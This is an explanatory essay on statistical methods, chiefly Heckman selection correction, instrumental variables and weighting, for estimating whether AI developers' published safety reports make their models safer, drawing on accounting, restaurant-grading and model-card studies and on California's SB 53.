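### Using model releases as time periods

A study of AI developers could treat successive model releases as its time periods. It would compare the last model each publisher released before its first safety report with the first model it released afterward, and compare non-publishers' models from around the same dates.

The dates matter because developers release models at different speeds. Suppose every developer's rate falls by 1 point a month, whether or not it publishes. If publishers release a model every three months and non-publishers every nine, publishers improve by 3 points between releases and non-publishers by 9. Comparing releases while ignoring their dates would make publishing look harmful by 6 points.

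Rapid changes in capability make the parallel trends assumption hard to defend even when the dates match. On Anthropic's coding test, the harmful compliance rate fell by about 17 points from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5. If ordinary progress is that large, a modest difference in progress between publishers and non-publishers could easily exceed a 5-point effect of publishing. A model that already fails only 3% of the time also cannot improve by 5 points. And the team would have to test the old models before companies withdraw them.

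Testing that begins before publication creates a different problem. Suppose publishers improved by an extra 3 points in the previous generation because they planned to publish and had already started testing more thoroughly. The previous models would already reflect part of the effect. The right baseline would be the gap of −22 points from two generations ago, giving an estimate of −30 − (−22) = −8 points. The same six averages can therefore support estimates of −2, −5 or −8, depending on why publishers were already improving faster. Internal records of when a company decided to publish would help to choose between these estimates, but outsiders rarely have them.

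Developers also choose which releases to document. A company might publish a full card for its flagship and nothing for a small, cheap model. If the flagship has a harmful compliance rate of 8% and the small model 20%, the 12-point difference may reflect their size rather than disclosure. Safety work on the flagship may also carry over to the small model, just as a company's 33/50 pledge could affect plants that had not joined. A comparison within the company would then miss part of the effect. Researchers can reduce both problems by deciding in advance which models to follow, such as each developer's most capable widely available model every six months, and by classifying developers by when they first published rather than each model separately.

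If a company has published since its first release, there is no earlier period to compare. A company that drops its report, as Meta did for Llama 4, can be compared before and after. But a company may do so because its test results were poor or because it cut its safety budget, and in either case its models could become less safe for reasons other than the missing report.

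## How does selection correction work, and what does it require?

Selection correction, which the economist James Heckman proposed in the 1970s, is meant to account for traits that nobody measured. The researcher models each developer's decision to publish, and uses the part of the decision that the model can't explain as evidence about the developer's unmeasured traits. Matching can't adjust for such traits, and comparisons over time remove their influence only if it stays constant.

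### Missing results and chosen reports

*Correcting for Self-Selection Based Endogeneity in Management Research* (Clougherty and Duso, 2015) uses wages to illustrate two problems that Heckman's method addresses. In the first, a researcher wants to know how much schooling raises women's wages but sees wages only for women who have jobs, and some of the unmeasured traits that affect wages may also affect the decision to work. Similarly, a researcher may have harmful compliance rates only for developers that publish. In the second, a researcher studying whether unions raise pay sees everyone's wages, but workers have chosen whether to join. The same problem arises when an independent team tests every model but developers choose whether to publish.

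When results come only from publishers, the correction can estimate the rates that other developers would have had if they had also published, but not the effect of publishing, because the data include no models built without a report.

### The equations

The choice equation gives each developer an inclination to publish:

Inclination = s + u, and the developer publishes if this is above zero

Here s is a score that the researcher calculates from measured traits such as size, and u stands for every unmeasured influence on the choice. The method assumes that u follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a developer with score s publishes with probability Φ(s), the share of the bell curve below s.

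The outcome equation is

Y = a + bX + δP + ε

where Y is the harmful compliance rate, X stands for measured traits, P is 1 for publishers and 0 for non-publishers, δ is the effect of publishing, and ε stands for unmeasured influences on the rate. If u and ε are correlated, an ordinary regression credits publishing with some of the influence of the unmeasured traits.

Nobody can observe u, but the bell curve gives its average among developers that made a particular choice:

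Average u among publishers = φ(s) / Φ(s)

Average u among non-publishers = −φ(s) / [1 − Φ(s)]

where φ(s) is the height of the curve at s. This correction term, λ, is known as the inverse Mills ratio. Heckman's method adds it to the outcome equation:

Y = a + bX + δP + cλ + remaining error

The coefficient c is the covariance between u and ε.

| Score (s) | Probability of publishing | λ for a publisher | λ for a non-publisher |
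|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 1.53 | −0.29 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.29 | −1.53 |

A developer that published despite a 16% chance of doing so probably had a strong reason that the researcher didn't measure, such as founders who care deeply about safety, so its correction term is large. A developer that published with an 84% chance needed no special reason, so its term is small. The term estimates how strongly unmeasured traits favoured publishing, on average, among developers with the same score and choice, but it doesn't identify those traits.

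Suppose c is −10 points, so a developer whose unmeasured inclination to publish is one standard deviation above average has a harmful compliance rate 10 points lower on average. Suppose also that every developer has a 50% chance of publishing. Selection then lowers the publishers' average by 0.80 × 10 = 8 points and raises the non-publishers' by 8, so the gap between them is about −16 points even if publishing has no effect. If publishing also lowered the rate by 5 points, the gap would be about −21, and a researcher who knew c could subtract the −16 points due to selection to recover the effect.

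The same figures show how the method handles missing results. If only publishers had results, and they averaged 10%, the estimated average for the whole industry, assuming everyone published, would be 18%.

### Two steps, and how they go wrong

The researcher has to estimate both s and c. They first use a probit regression, which assumes that u is normal, to estimate each developer's probability of publishing. They then calculate λ for each developer and include it in an ordinary linear regression of the outcome. The simple version of this method assumes that publishing has the same effect on every developer.

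*Is the Magic Still There?* (Bushway, Johnson and Slocum, 2007) reviewed 25 articles in *Criminology* that used some form of the method. Fewer than a quarter used a probit for the first step. Many appeared to put the predicted probability into the second step instead of the inverse Mills ratio, and only three clearly used the ratio. None discussed correcting the standard errors, which an ordinary second-step regression understates. In the paper's own analysis of criminal sentences, the uncorrected standard errors were 10–30% too small.

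Standard software now prevents most of these mistakes, but researchers can still apply the method to the wrong kind of outcome. The second step is a linear regression, so it suits a harmful compliance rate better than a yes-or-no outcome such as whether a developer had a serious incident.

### Why the method needs an exclusion restriction

In the first table, the large developers had a 75% chance of publishing and the small ones a 25% chance. The correction term is 0.42 for A, B and C, 1.27 for D, −1.27 for E, and −0.42 for F, G and H. It is 1.69 higher for publishers than for non-publishers in both size groups, so it adds no information to a regression that already includes size and publication. That regression therefore can't separate the effect of publishing from selection. Adjusting for size alone gives a gap of −19 points, and the data are equally consistent with all 19 points being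 the effect of publishing or all 19 being selection.

Groups with other probabilities would provide very little information for the regression. Selection adds 1.60 × c to the gap among developers with a 50% chance of publishing and 1.81 × c among those with a 16% chance. If c is −10 and the true effect is −5, the two gaps are −21.0 and −23.1. A researcher who trusted the bell curve could recover the −5 from that small difference. But if a testing error raised or lowered the −23.1 by 2 points, the estimated effect would be about −20 or +10, respectively.

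That calculation also depends entirely on the assumed distribution. If the unmeasured influences were spread evenly over a range instead of forming a bell curve, selection could add the same amount to both gaps, and comparing the gaps would reveal nothing. A researcher can't check the shape directly, because u is unobserved.

An exclusion restriction supplies better information. It requires a variable that shifts the choice to publish but doesn't affect the outcome in any other way. Suppose an industry association offers free help with writing and formatting safety reports, but only to companies whose names begin with A to M. The offer raises the chance of publishing from 16% to 84% and is otherwise unrelated to safety. The results below assume that c is −10, the effect is −5, and the average rate would be 30% if nobody published.

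| | No help offered | Help offered |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of publishing | 16% | 84% |
| Publishers' average rate | 9.7% | 22.1% |
| Non-publishers' average rate | 32.9% | 45.3% |
| Average rate of all developers | 29.2% | 25.8% |

Publishers without help average 12.4 points lower than publishers with it. Both groups published, so the effect of publishing can't explain this difference. It arises because companies that published without help were unusually keen to do so. Their correction term is 1.53, compared with 0.29 for publishers with help. Dividing 12.4 by the difference of 1.24 gives the size of c, 10 points. Selection therefore accounts for about 18 of the 23 points between publishers and non-publishers in each column, which leaves an effect of −5. A 2-point error in the 12.4 would change the estimate of c by only 1.6 points, compared with 9 in the calculation that relied on the bell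 curve.

The bottom row gives the same answer without the bell-curve assumption. The offer lowered the average rate by 3.4 points and raised the share of publishers by 68 percentage points. Dividing the first change by the second gives −3.4 / 0.68 = −5, which economists call an instrumental-variables estimate. Peel (2014), in *Addressing unobserved endogeneity bias in accounting studies*, explains that instrumental-variables methods replace the actual choice with the choice predicted in the first step, while Heckman's method keeps the actual choice and adds a control for the part the first step leaves unexplained.

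The variable has to predict publication strongly, and the researcher needs a reason to believe that it affects the outcome only through publication. Bushway and colleagues warn that leaving an important influence out of the outcome equation doesn't make it a valid exclusion restriction. They found potentially valid restrictions in only four of the 25 criminology articles. Without one, the correction term may be so closely correlated with the other variables that the uncorrected estimate, though biased, is likely to be closer to the truth than the corrected one.

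### Unstable results in accounting

Accounting researchers use the method often, because companies choose their auditors and much of what they disclose. Lennox, Francis and Wang (2012), in *Selection models in accounting research*, surveyed 75 recent articles in leading journals and found that many applied the method mechanically. When they estimated examples based on earlier research and made fairly minor changes to the equations, the models could produce "quite literally any possible outcome". Peel (2018), in *Addressing Unobserved Selection Bias in Accounting Studies*, quotes their conclusion that results can be unreliable when researchers choose exclusion restrictions ad hoc or use none.

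The problem extends beyond accounting. Clougherty and Duso examined 55 studies in the *Strategic Management Journal* that tried to correct for firms choosing their own strategies. Eight clearly lacked an exclusion restriction, meaning a variable that appears only in the choice equation, and another 13 may have lacked one. *Misaccounting for endogeneity* covers 165 papers on strategy and organisations from 1995 to 2016, only 54 of which claimed a valid exclusion restriction. Its simulation shows that, without a valid restriction, Heckman's method is often less reliable than ordinary regression.

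Studies of audit fees show how much results can depend on the correction. The largest audit firms charge more than small ones, but their clients also differ. *The large audit firm fee premium* (Ireland and Lennox, 2002) found that the premium more than doubled after correcting for clients' choice of auditor. *Self-selection of auditors and audit pricing in private firms* (Chaney, Jeter and Shivakumar, 2004) also corrected for that choice and found no premium on average. It covered only private companies, which may explain part of the difference. The method could also explain some of it, given how sensitive these models are.

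Agreement between the corrected and uncorrected estimates shows that selection is not a problem only if the correction was valid. Researchers often draw this conclusion when the two estimates agree, but a weak correction can produce a similar estimate by accident, or have a standard error so large that almost any uncorrected estimate would be compatible with it.

Peel recommends a check that needs no exclusion restriction. Hidden bias is smallest when the chance of publishing is 50%, so a researcher can restrict a matched comparison to developers with chances between, say, 33% and 67% and see whether the estimate changes. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In the invented example, selection produces a gap of −18 points when the chance of publishing is 16% and −16 points when it is 50%. The check also can't be used on the eight developers in the first table, because their chances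 are all 25% or 75%.

### German companies that adopted fuller reporting

In the late 1990s some German companies replaced the national accounting rules with international or US standards, which generally required them to disclose more. In *The economic consequences of increased disclosure*, Leuz and Verrecchia (1999) asked whether the switch reduced the information gap between investors. As signs of the gap, they used trading volume and the bid-ask spread, the difference between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell a share. Dealers tend to widen the spread when they fear trading with someone better informed.

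The companies that switched had narrower spreads and more trading than those that kept the German rules. Sackley (2002), in *The Economic Consequences of Increased Disclosure (Digest Summary)*, describes both differences as statistically significant. The version published in 2000 is a standard example of the Heckman correction in accounting, where the choice is the decision to switch and the outcomes are the market measures.

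The study is well designed. Its outcomes came from the stock market, so they could be measured whether or not a company chose to disclose more. The change in reporting was also large. Leuz and Verrecchia suggest that earlier US studies had mixed results partly because US rules already required so much disclosure that voluntary additions made little difference. A study of AI developers could face a similar problem if it compared detailed system cards with slightly less detailed ones.

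An exclusion restriction is still hard to find in this setting. A listing on a foreign exchange, for instance, would give a German company a reason to adopt foreign standards, but it would also bring in new investors, who could narrow the spread even if the company's reports stayed the same. The results also concern what investors know rather than how companies behave. And changing accounting standards commits a company to fuller reports in future years, which publishing a system card does not.

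### Environmental reporting in Italy

Agovino, Cerciello and Taddeo (2026), in *Selection Bias in ESG Reporting*, applied the two-step method to Italian listed companies from 2013 to 2023. They wanted to know whether investors value environmental performance, but had environmental data only for companies that disclosed it. Companies were more likely to disclose if they had better attendance at board meetings, more independent boards, or a committee on social responsibility.

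After the correction, companies with a stronger environmental commitment had a higher Tobin's Q, which is a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Agovino and colleagues conclude that an estimate without the correction would have understated this link, so researchers can't assume that removing selection bias will shrink a result.

The boards' traits plausibly predict disclosure but would make poor exclusion restrictions, because investors may pay more for a well-run company whether or not it discloses. According to *Does ESG disclosure influence firm performance*, an Italian decree required companies with more than 500 employees to report on their social and environmental activities from 2017, partway through the period. For those companies, a model of the decision to disclose may partly describe compliance with the law rather than a voluntary choice.

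This study is about the value of environmental performance, and it treats disclosure as the reason some data are missing. Even a perfect correction therefore wouldn't show that disclosure reduced pollution or raised a company's value. An equivalent study of AI might test whether customers pay more for safer models, using safety results that only some developers publish.

### Candidate variables for AI developers

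The obvious candidates for an exclusion restriction among AI developers could all affect safety by some other route.

| Candidate | How it could affect publication | How it could affect safety directly |
|---|---|---|
| Legal exposure | Lawyers may advise against putting known risks in writing | The threat of lawsuits is also a reason to build safer models |
| Country | Customs and official expectations about reporting differ | Rules on content and the supply of safety researchers differ too |
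| Stock market listing | Listed companies have staff and procedures for public reporting | They may also have more money for safety, or more pressure to release quickly |
| Rivals' publication | A developer may not want to be the only one without a card | It can copy the safeguards that rivals' cards describe |
| Customers' requests for documents | Some buyers won't consider a product without a card | The same buyers may insist on stronger safeguards |

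A stock market listing seems a better candidate than legal exposure because it probably has a weaker direct link to refusal training. But several leading developers belong to large listed groups, so a listing also reflects size and wealth. Adjusting for size and wealth would help, but it would leave less variation in listing status with which to predict publication.

Small direct effects matter because the method magnifies them. Suppose developers in one country are 20 percentage points more likely to publish than those in another, and publishing lowers harmful compliance by 5 points. The difference in publication would then make the first country's average rate 1 point lower. If its content rules separately lower the rate by 2 points, the total difference is 3 points. The instrumental-variables estimate is this total difference divided by the difference in publication rates, or −3 / 0.2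 = −15 points, which is three times the true effect.

A chance event just before release can't show whether expecting to publish makes developers more careful. Suppose the only manager who can approve a system card falls ill that week, so the developer releases the model without one for reasons unrelated to safety. The model is already finished, so missing the deadline can't change how carefully the developer tested it. The study would find no effect on the released model even if expecting to publish had led to more careful work. To capture that effect, the event would have to change the developer's plans months earlier, but then it would also have more time to affect safety in other ways. A new law can sometimes provide a suitable outside change, but few other events are likely to.

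Having only about a dozen developers also limits the method, because one unusual decision could change the estimated probabilities for all of them, and therefore every correction term.

### Weighting for missing test results

When the problem is missing results rather than the effect of publishing, there is an alternative that needs neither an exclusion restriction nor a bell curve. Inverse-probability weighting gives each developer with a known result a weight of one divided by its estimated chance of having one:

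Weighted average = Σ (Yᵢ / eᵢ) / Σ (1 / eᵢ)

where i runs over the developers with results and eᵢ is the probability that a developer with i's traits has a result. A developer with a 20% chance gets a weight of 5, because it stands in for itself and four similar developers whose results are missing.

Suppose there are ten large and ten small developers. Eight large ones publish results averaging 10%, and two small ones publish results averaging 30%. The simple average, 14%, gives too much weight to large developers. Weighting each large publisher by 1.25 (10/8) and each small one by 5 (10/2) gives an average of 20%.

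The weighted estimate is correct only if the developers that published results are typical of others with the same measured traits. Disclosure theory gives reason to doubt this, since developers with bad results have more reason to hide them. If the eight small developers that did not publish average 50%, and the large non-publishers resemble the large publishers, the true industry average is 28%. In that case, weighting corrects for size but not for small developers withholding bad results. Heckman's method is meant to correct for both, but it requires stronger assumptions.

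Weighting is more promising for results that third parties produce, because the developer doesn't choose whether they exist. Outsiders seem to choose which models to test mainly by popularity, which is easier to measure than a company's reasons for silence. A researcher could use downloads or user numbers to estimate each non-publisher's chance of having an outside test result, then give more weight to the less popular ones that were tested. To estimate the effect of publishing, the researcher would multiply these weights by the ones that make non-publishers resemble publishers in size and other traits. Any unmeasured difference between publishers and non-publishers, such as safety culture, would still bias the result.

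Very small probabilities are also a problem, because a developer with a 2% chance of having a result gets a weight of 50, and its score could dominate the average. No weight can represent a class of developers that never has results, which is the same problem as a lack of overlap in matching.

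## Can a new law or an experiment supply the missing comparison?

Each candidate variable for an exclusion restriction could affect safety even if a developer published no report. Choosing publishers by lottery would solve this problem, but no researcher can do that among the leading AI companies. A small experiment may be possible elsewhere, and a new law can partly solve the problem by requiring developers to publish regardless of the state of their models.

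### Which developers the estimate describes

An outside push changes the decisions of only some developers. In the earlier example of free help with writing reports, the offer raised the share of publishers from 16% to 84%. If the offer discouraged no one from publishing, 16% of developers would have published anyway, 16% did not publish even with help, and 68% published only because of the offer. The estimated effect applies to that 68%, whom economists call compliers.

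Suppose publishing lowers harmful compliance by 8 points at developers that publish unprompted, but by 4 points at those that need help. The offer then lowers the average rate by 0.68 × 4 = 2.7 points, and dividing by 0.68 gives an effect of −4 points. This is correct for the developers that need help (the compliers), but it is half the effect at those that publish unprompted.

A law that compels every developer to publish affects those that had not published voluntarily. In the first table these are E to H, and the table doesn't give their rates with a report. Suppose a compulsory report would lower E's rate from 13% to 8%, and the rates of F, G and H from 49% to 48% each. The four would then average 38% instead of 40%, an effect of −2 points. A regulator deciding whether to compel publication needs this figure. It doesn't measure the effect of the voluntary reports published by A to D,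 which lowered those developers' rate by 5 points in the example.

### Adding cards to models on Hugging Face

In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues counted 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. About 43% had a model card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The average model with a card therefore had about 13 times as many downloads as the average model without one. But developers may put more effort into models they expect to be popular, and well-known laboratories may both write cards and attract users.

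Liang and colleagues tested the effect of model cards by adding detailed ones to models that lacked them. They considered models that ranked in the top 5,000 by downloads, dated from 2021 or 2022, and had no card or one of at most 100 words. One author, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards for 42 of these models. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was about 600 words long. The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and 16 the week after. For comparison, they randomly drew 92 models that met the same conditions and made no changes to them.

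They divided each model's weekly downloads by its own earlier average, so that a few very popular models couldn't dominate the result. They then used difference-in-differences to compare the three weeks before the upload with the three weeks after.

| | Models that received a card | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| First batch (26 cards) | +2.2% (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9) | +2.4% (0.5 to 4.4) |
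| Second batch (16 cards) | +29.0% (10.6 to 47.5) | No significant change (p = 0.30) |

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because people download fewer models then, whatever the quality of the card. This doesn't explain the difference between the batches very well, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads.

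Chance does not easily explain the difference between the two increases either, which is about 27 points with a standard error of about 10. However, a few models with sudden surges could make an interval based on 16 models misleading. Counting every model equally gives an overall increase of about 12%, while weighting each batch by its precision gives about 3%.

The journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), omits the experiment from its abstract and presents it in a supplementary figure. It uses a form of regression that gives extreme values less influence, and still describes the effect as moderate.

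It is also unclear how the team chose which models would receive cards. They drew the comparison models at random, but they don't say that they randomly assigned eligible models to the two groups. If the employee favoured models with plenty of public information to summarise, those models might have been gaining users anyway.

Even the top of the second batch's interval, 47.5%, is far smaller than a 13-fold difference. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the experiment covered only models that were already popular and followed them for three weeks. Still, most of the raw gap probably has causes other than the cards.

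The experiment measured usage, and even a larger version could not measure an effect on safety. Someone outside the development team wrote the cards after the models were finished, so the models stayed the same. Any change in downloads shows how readers respond to a card, not whether expecting to publish makes developers more careful.

To test that, researchers would have to intervene earlier. They could randomly choose some developers, offer them help with a safety report before they finish a model, and have an independent team test every model later. They would need a large sample, because an offer that persuades only a few more developers to publish can barely change the group's average. Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised studies that measure more than downloads.

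### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

A law can change how businesses behave because they know the public will see their results. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie studied Los Angeles County's introduction of restaurant hygiene grades. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A month later the county voted for grade cards, and from 16 January 1998 inspectors gave every restaurant a card after its next inspection. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C, while lower scores appeared as numbers.

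Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to make restaurants display the card. Until a city required display, its restaurants could choose. By the end of 1998, about 80% of restaurants were in places that required display. Jin and Leslie found no significant link between when a city adopted the rule and the traits of its restaurants, and they attribute the delays to bureaucracy.

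The average inspection score rose from about 75 to about 90 over the three years they studied, but they estimate that two changes in the scoring rules account for about 10 of those 15 points. By their estimate, compulsory display raised scores by 4.40 points and voluntary display by 3.25. The difference is significant only at the 10% level, and it is not significant in a version of the model that keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100.

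Customers also reacted. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Under voluntary display, revenue rose by 3.3% at restaurants with an A, and the changes at those with a B or C did not differ significantly from that.

Jin and Leslie warn against concluding that voluntary disclosure works nearly as well as mandatory disclosure, because restaurants in the voluntary cities probably expected their own city to require display soon and may have cleaned up in advance. The voluntary estimate also covers every graded restaurant in those cities, including any that did not display the card. If only half displayed it and the rest changed nothing, the effect on those that displayed it would be 6.5 points.

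The comparison between compulsory and voluntary display is also stronger than the estimate of the effect of grading. Once grading began, inspectors gave a card to every restaurant they visited, so there was no ungraded group to compare them with over the same period. The estimates of 4.40 and 3.25 points therefore depend mainly on comparing scores before and after January 1998.

### Did the grades reduce food poisoning?

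Scores could rise because kitchens became cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group, reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, and that similar grades in San Diego led to grade inflation. Jin and Leslie therefore also looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors do not control. Admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They also checked admissions for digestive disorders unrelated to food, which restaurant grades should not affect.

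This finding influenced policy in many places. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, traced the drop to a salmonella outbreak that was fading by 1998. The outbreak was one of the largest in California's history and had struck the south of the state a few years earlier, apparently mainly because of contaminated eggs from a single ranch. Neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, had almost the same history of salmonella.

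| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grading begins in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

A researcher who used Orange County as the only comparison for 1998 would conclude that the grades had increased illness. Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, applying the original method to the other counties of Southern California as if they had introduced grades in 1998. The estimated effect was a fall in admissions of about a quarter, similar to the estimate for Los Angeles.

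The original model also assumed that hospital admissions for food poisoning and for other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues dropped this assumption and used the rest of Southern California for comparison, the effect disappeared. They add that most large cities in the county made display compulsory within a year, so the "voluntary" estimate for hospital admissions mostly reflects 1998 and the "compulsory" estimate mostly reflects 1999.

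In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell relative to the rest of the state, but report that the fall is not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. The grades may still have affected illness. In a working-paper version, Ho and colleagues note that the more reliable designs could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks cause most of the admissions.

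Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue or offer evidence against them. But without the hospital result, it is harder to tell whether higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens. A study of an AI disclosure law would have the same difficulty if its only evidence were the test results that developers publish, since those could improve because the tests became easier or because the models became safer.

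### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in effect since 1 January 2026. A developer's duties under it depend on the computing power used in training and the combined annual revenue of the developer and its affiliates (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| Developer | What it must publish with each new model |
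|---|---|
| Has trained no model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Nothing |
| Has passed 10²⁶ operations, with revenue of up to $500 million | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use |
| Has passed 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | All of the above, plus summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement |

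The largest developers must also publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A system card that contains the required information satisfies the duty to report on each model. Because the middle group doesn't have to publish any safety results, a study of compulsory safety reporting has to focus on the companies above $500 million.

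The act notes that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily. A duty to publish changes little for a company that already published detailed safety reports. The law is more useful for studying large developers that hadn't published, because it gives them a reason to start that is unrelated to how their own models performed. A researcher can measure how these developers' models changed after the law, then subtract the change over the same period in models from companies that published throughout.

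Suppose the four non-publishers in the first table become subject to such a law, and their average rate falls from 40% to 35% in the next generation of models. If the existing publishers' rate falls from 10% to 7% over the same period, the estimated effect of compulsory publication is −5 − (−3) = −2 points. This assumes that the law had no effect on the existing publishers. If the law caused 1 point of their 3-point improvement, the correct estimate would be −3 points.

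The law also does more than require developers to publish reports. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains that developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They may not retaliate against staff who report safety risks, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These duties began on the same day as compulsory publication and could make models safer even if publication had no effect, so the law fails the exclusion restriction as an instrument for publication. Comparing models from before and after the law would estimate the effect of the whole law.

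The "before" period is also uncertain. The bill dates from January 2025 and the governor signed it that September, so a developer that released a model in November may already have been preparing for it. A developer that released a model in January 2026 had probably done most of the training before the bill became law. A researcher could avoid both problems by comparing models from 2024 with models from late 2026, but safety techniques and the models themselves could change for other reasons in those two years.

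### Developers near the thresholds

A legal threshold sometimes offers a better comparison. A company with revenue of $510 million probably resembles one with $490 million in most respects other than its legal duties. If many developers had revenues close to the $500 million threshold, a researcher could use a regression discontinuity design, comparing harmful compliance just above and just below it.

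Few AI developers are likely to be that close to the revenue threshold. Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is so expensive that companies with modest revenue rarely do it. And because the act counts affiliates' revenue, a small laboratory inside a large technology group is far above the threshold even if it earns almost nothing itself. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was under discussion. Companies between those figures would make a natural comparison group because they narrowly avoided the stricter duties, but there may be only a few.

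Many developers keep their training compute secret, so an outsider may not know which side of the 10²⁶-operation threshold a model is on. A developer can also stop training just short of the threshold to avoid the law. If the developers most reluctant to publish did this, comparing developers just below the threshold with those just above it would still produce selection bias.

### Other events of 2026

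In Los Angeles, the salmonella outbreak misled researchers because it faded just as grading began. Several events could mislead a study of SB 53 in the same way. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because it could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities. This alarmed the White House, which until then had mostly opposed regulation. In June it set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release.

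Around the same time, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. xAI had one of the two lowest scores in the 2025 Transparency Index, so a disclosure law might be expected to affect it. If xAI's models became safer during 2026, a researcher would have to work out whether the cause was the law or the government's tests. Subtracting the change at Anthropic and OpenAI would not separate the two effects, because their agreements began earlier.

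The breaches Anthropic disclosed in July could also have led every developer to tighten its safeguards. If former non-publishers had fewer safeguards and so more to fix, they may have improved more than existing publishers for this reason alone.

### The European code and New York's law

Cities in Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades at different times, and each restaurant was in only one city. AI laws also start at different times, but a developer generally sells the same model everywhere. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's SB 53. New Yorkers can already read any report a company publishes to comply with SB 53, so that company cannot serve as an example of a developer with no duty to publish.

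The two laws differ in some details. CSIS notes that RAISE requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and, unlike SB 53, does not protect whistleblowers. These differences would matter if some developers came under only one of the laws. But a large company covered by both will mostly be adding to existing duties in January 2027, so any change in its models would be weak evidence of the effect of a first safety report.

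The EU's AI Act has broader coverage than US bills. CSIS finds that its thresholds are lower, that regulators can designate smaller models, and that it covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Companies chose whether to sign the Act's Code of Practice, and those that signed were already somewhat more open, so comparing them with non-signatories is not a natural experiment.

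The laws also differ in who receives the information. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* that SB 53 requires disclosure to the public, while similar duties in the EU's act require disclosure to regulators. In principle, this difference could help separate the effect of public pressure from the effect of having to write the information down. Researchers could compare a developer that sold only in Europe, and so reported to a regulator, with a similar one that sold only in California, and so published. But the largest developers sell in both places, so they have to do both.

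### Compelled and voluntary publication

Even a perfect study of SB 53 might not show what voluntary system cards achieve, partly because the law mainly changes the behaviour of developers that had decided not to publish. Some may have had poor results to hide, and could have the most to gain from public pressure. Others may have run few tests and have little to report. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of voluntary restaurant grading, finds that even the better restaurants with an A often did not display it, while weaker ones with an A and better ones with a B displayed theirs to stand out. Requiring every restaurant to display its grade would affect these groups very differently.

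Reports required by law may also differ from voluntary ones. According to the committee's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A company that has to publish may write as little as the law allows, while one that chooses to publish may want to impress customers or other researchers. Lawyers might also advise a company to cut a long voluntary card down to the legal minimum, because detailed claims give regulators more to check and a false statement about catastrophic risk can now lead to a penalty. However, the threat of a penalty could also make the remaining claims more reliable.

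The 4.40-point increase under compulsory display of restaurant grade cards in Los Angeles is weak evidence that compulsory system cards would improve safety. Government inspectors gave every restaurant the same kind of card, so customers could easily compare grades, whereas developers under SB 53 design their own tests and summarise their own results. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) reports that Leslie himself doubted whether the lesson would carry over to health insurers, who might aim for the best grade even if the criteria were not the right ones for them.

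Requiring every developer to publish also means that customers can no longer infer anything from a developer's silence, so they have to judge the contents of the reports instead. If they can't tell a thorough report from an evasive one, a developer may gain less from a good report than it did when publishing set it apart from its rivals.

### What remains voluntary

Much of what appears in a system card is still voluntary in California, though the act encourages developers to disclose more than it requires. Developers that have not passed 10²⁶ operations don't have to publish anything, and those in the middle group can leave out safety. Companies above $500 million must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but they don't have to publish full test results, refusal rates for everyday harmful requests, or tests for bias, privacy or child safety. They also don't have to hire outside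 evaluators. They send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to a state office, which keeps the summaries confidential.

A study that covers 2026 therefore can't classify a whole system card as voluntary or compulsory, because the law may require some sections and the company may have chosen to add others.

This division could support a more precise comparison. A researcher could study a large developer that had not published before, measuring how often its models help with a catastrophic harm, such as building a biological weapon, and how often they comply with everyday harmful requests, before and after the law. If the first rate fell by 6 percentage points and the second by 4, the extra 2 points might be the effect of compulsory reporting. Any improvement that affected both kinds of request equally would cancel out.

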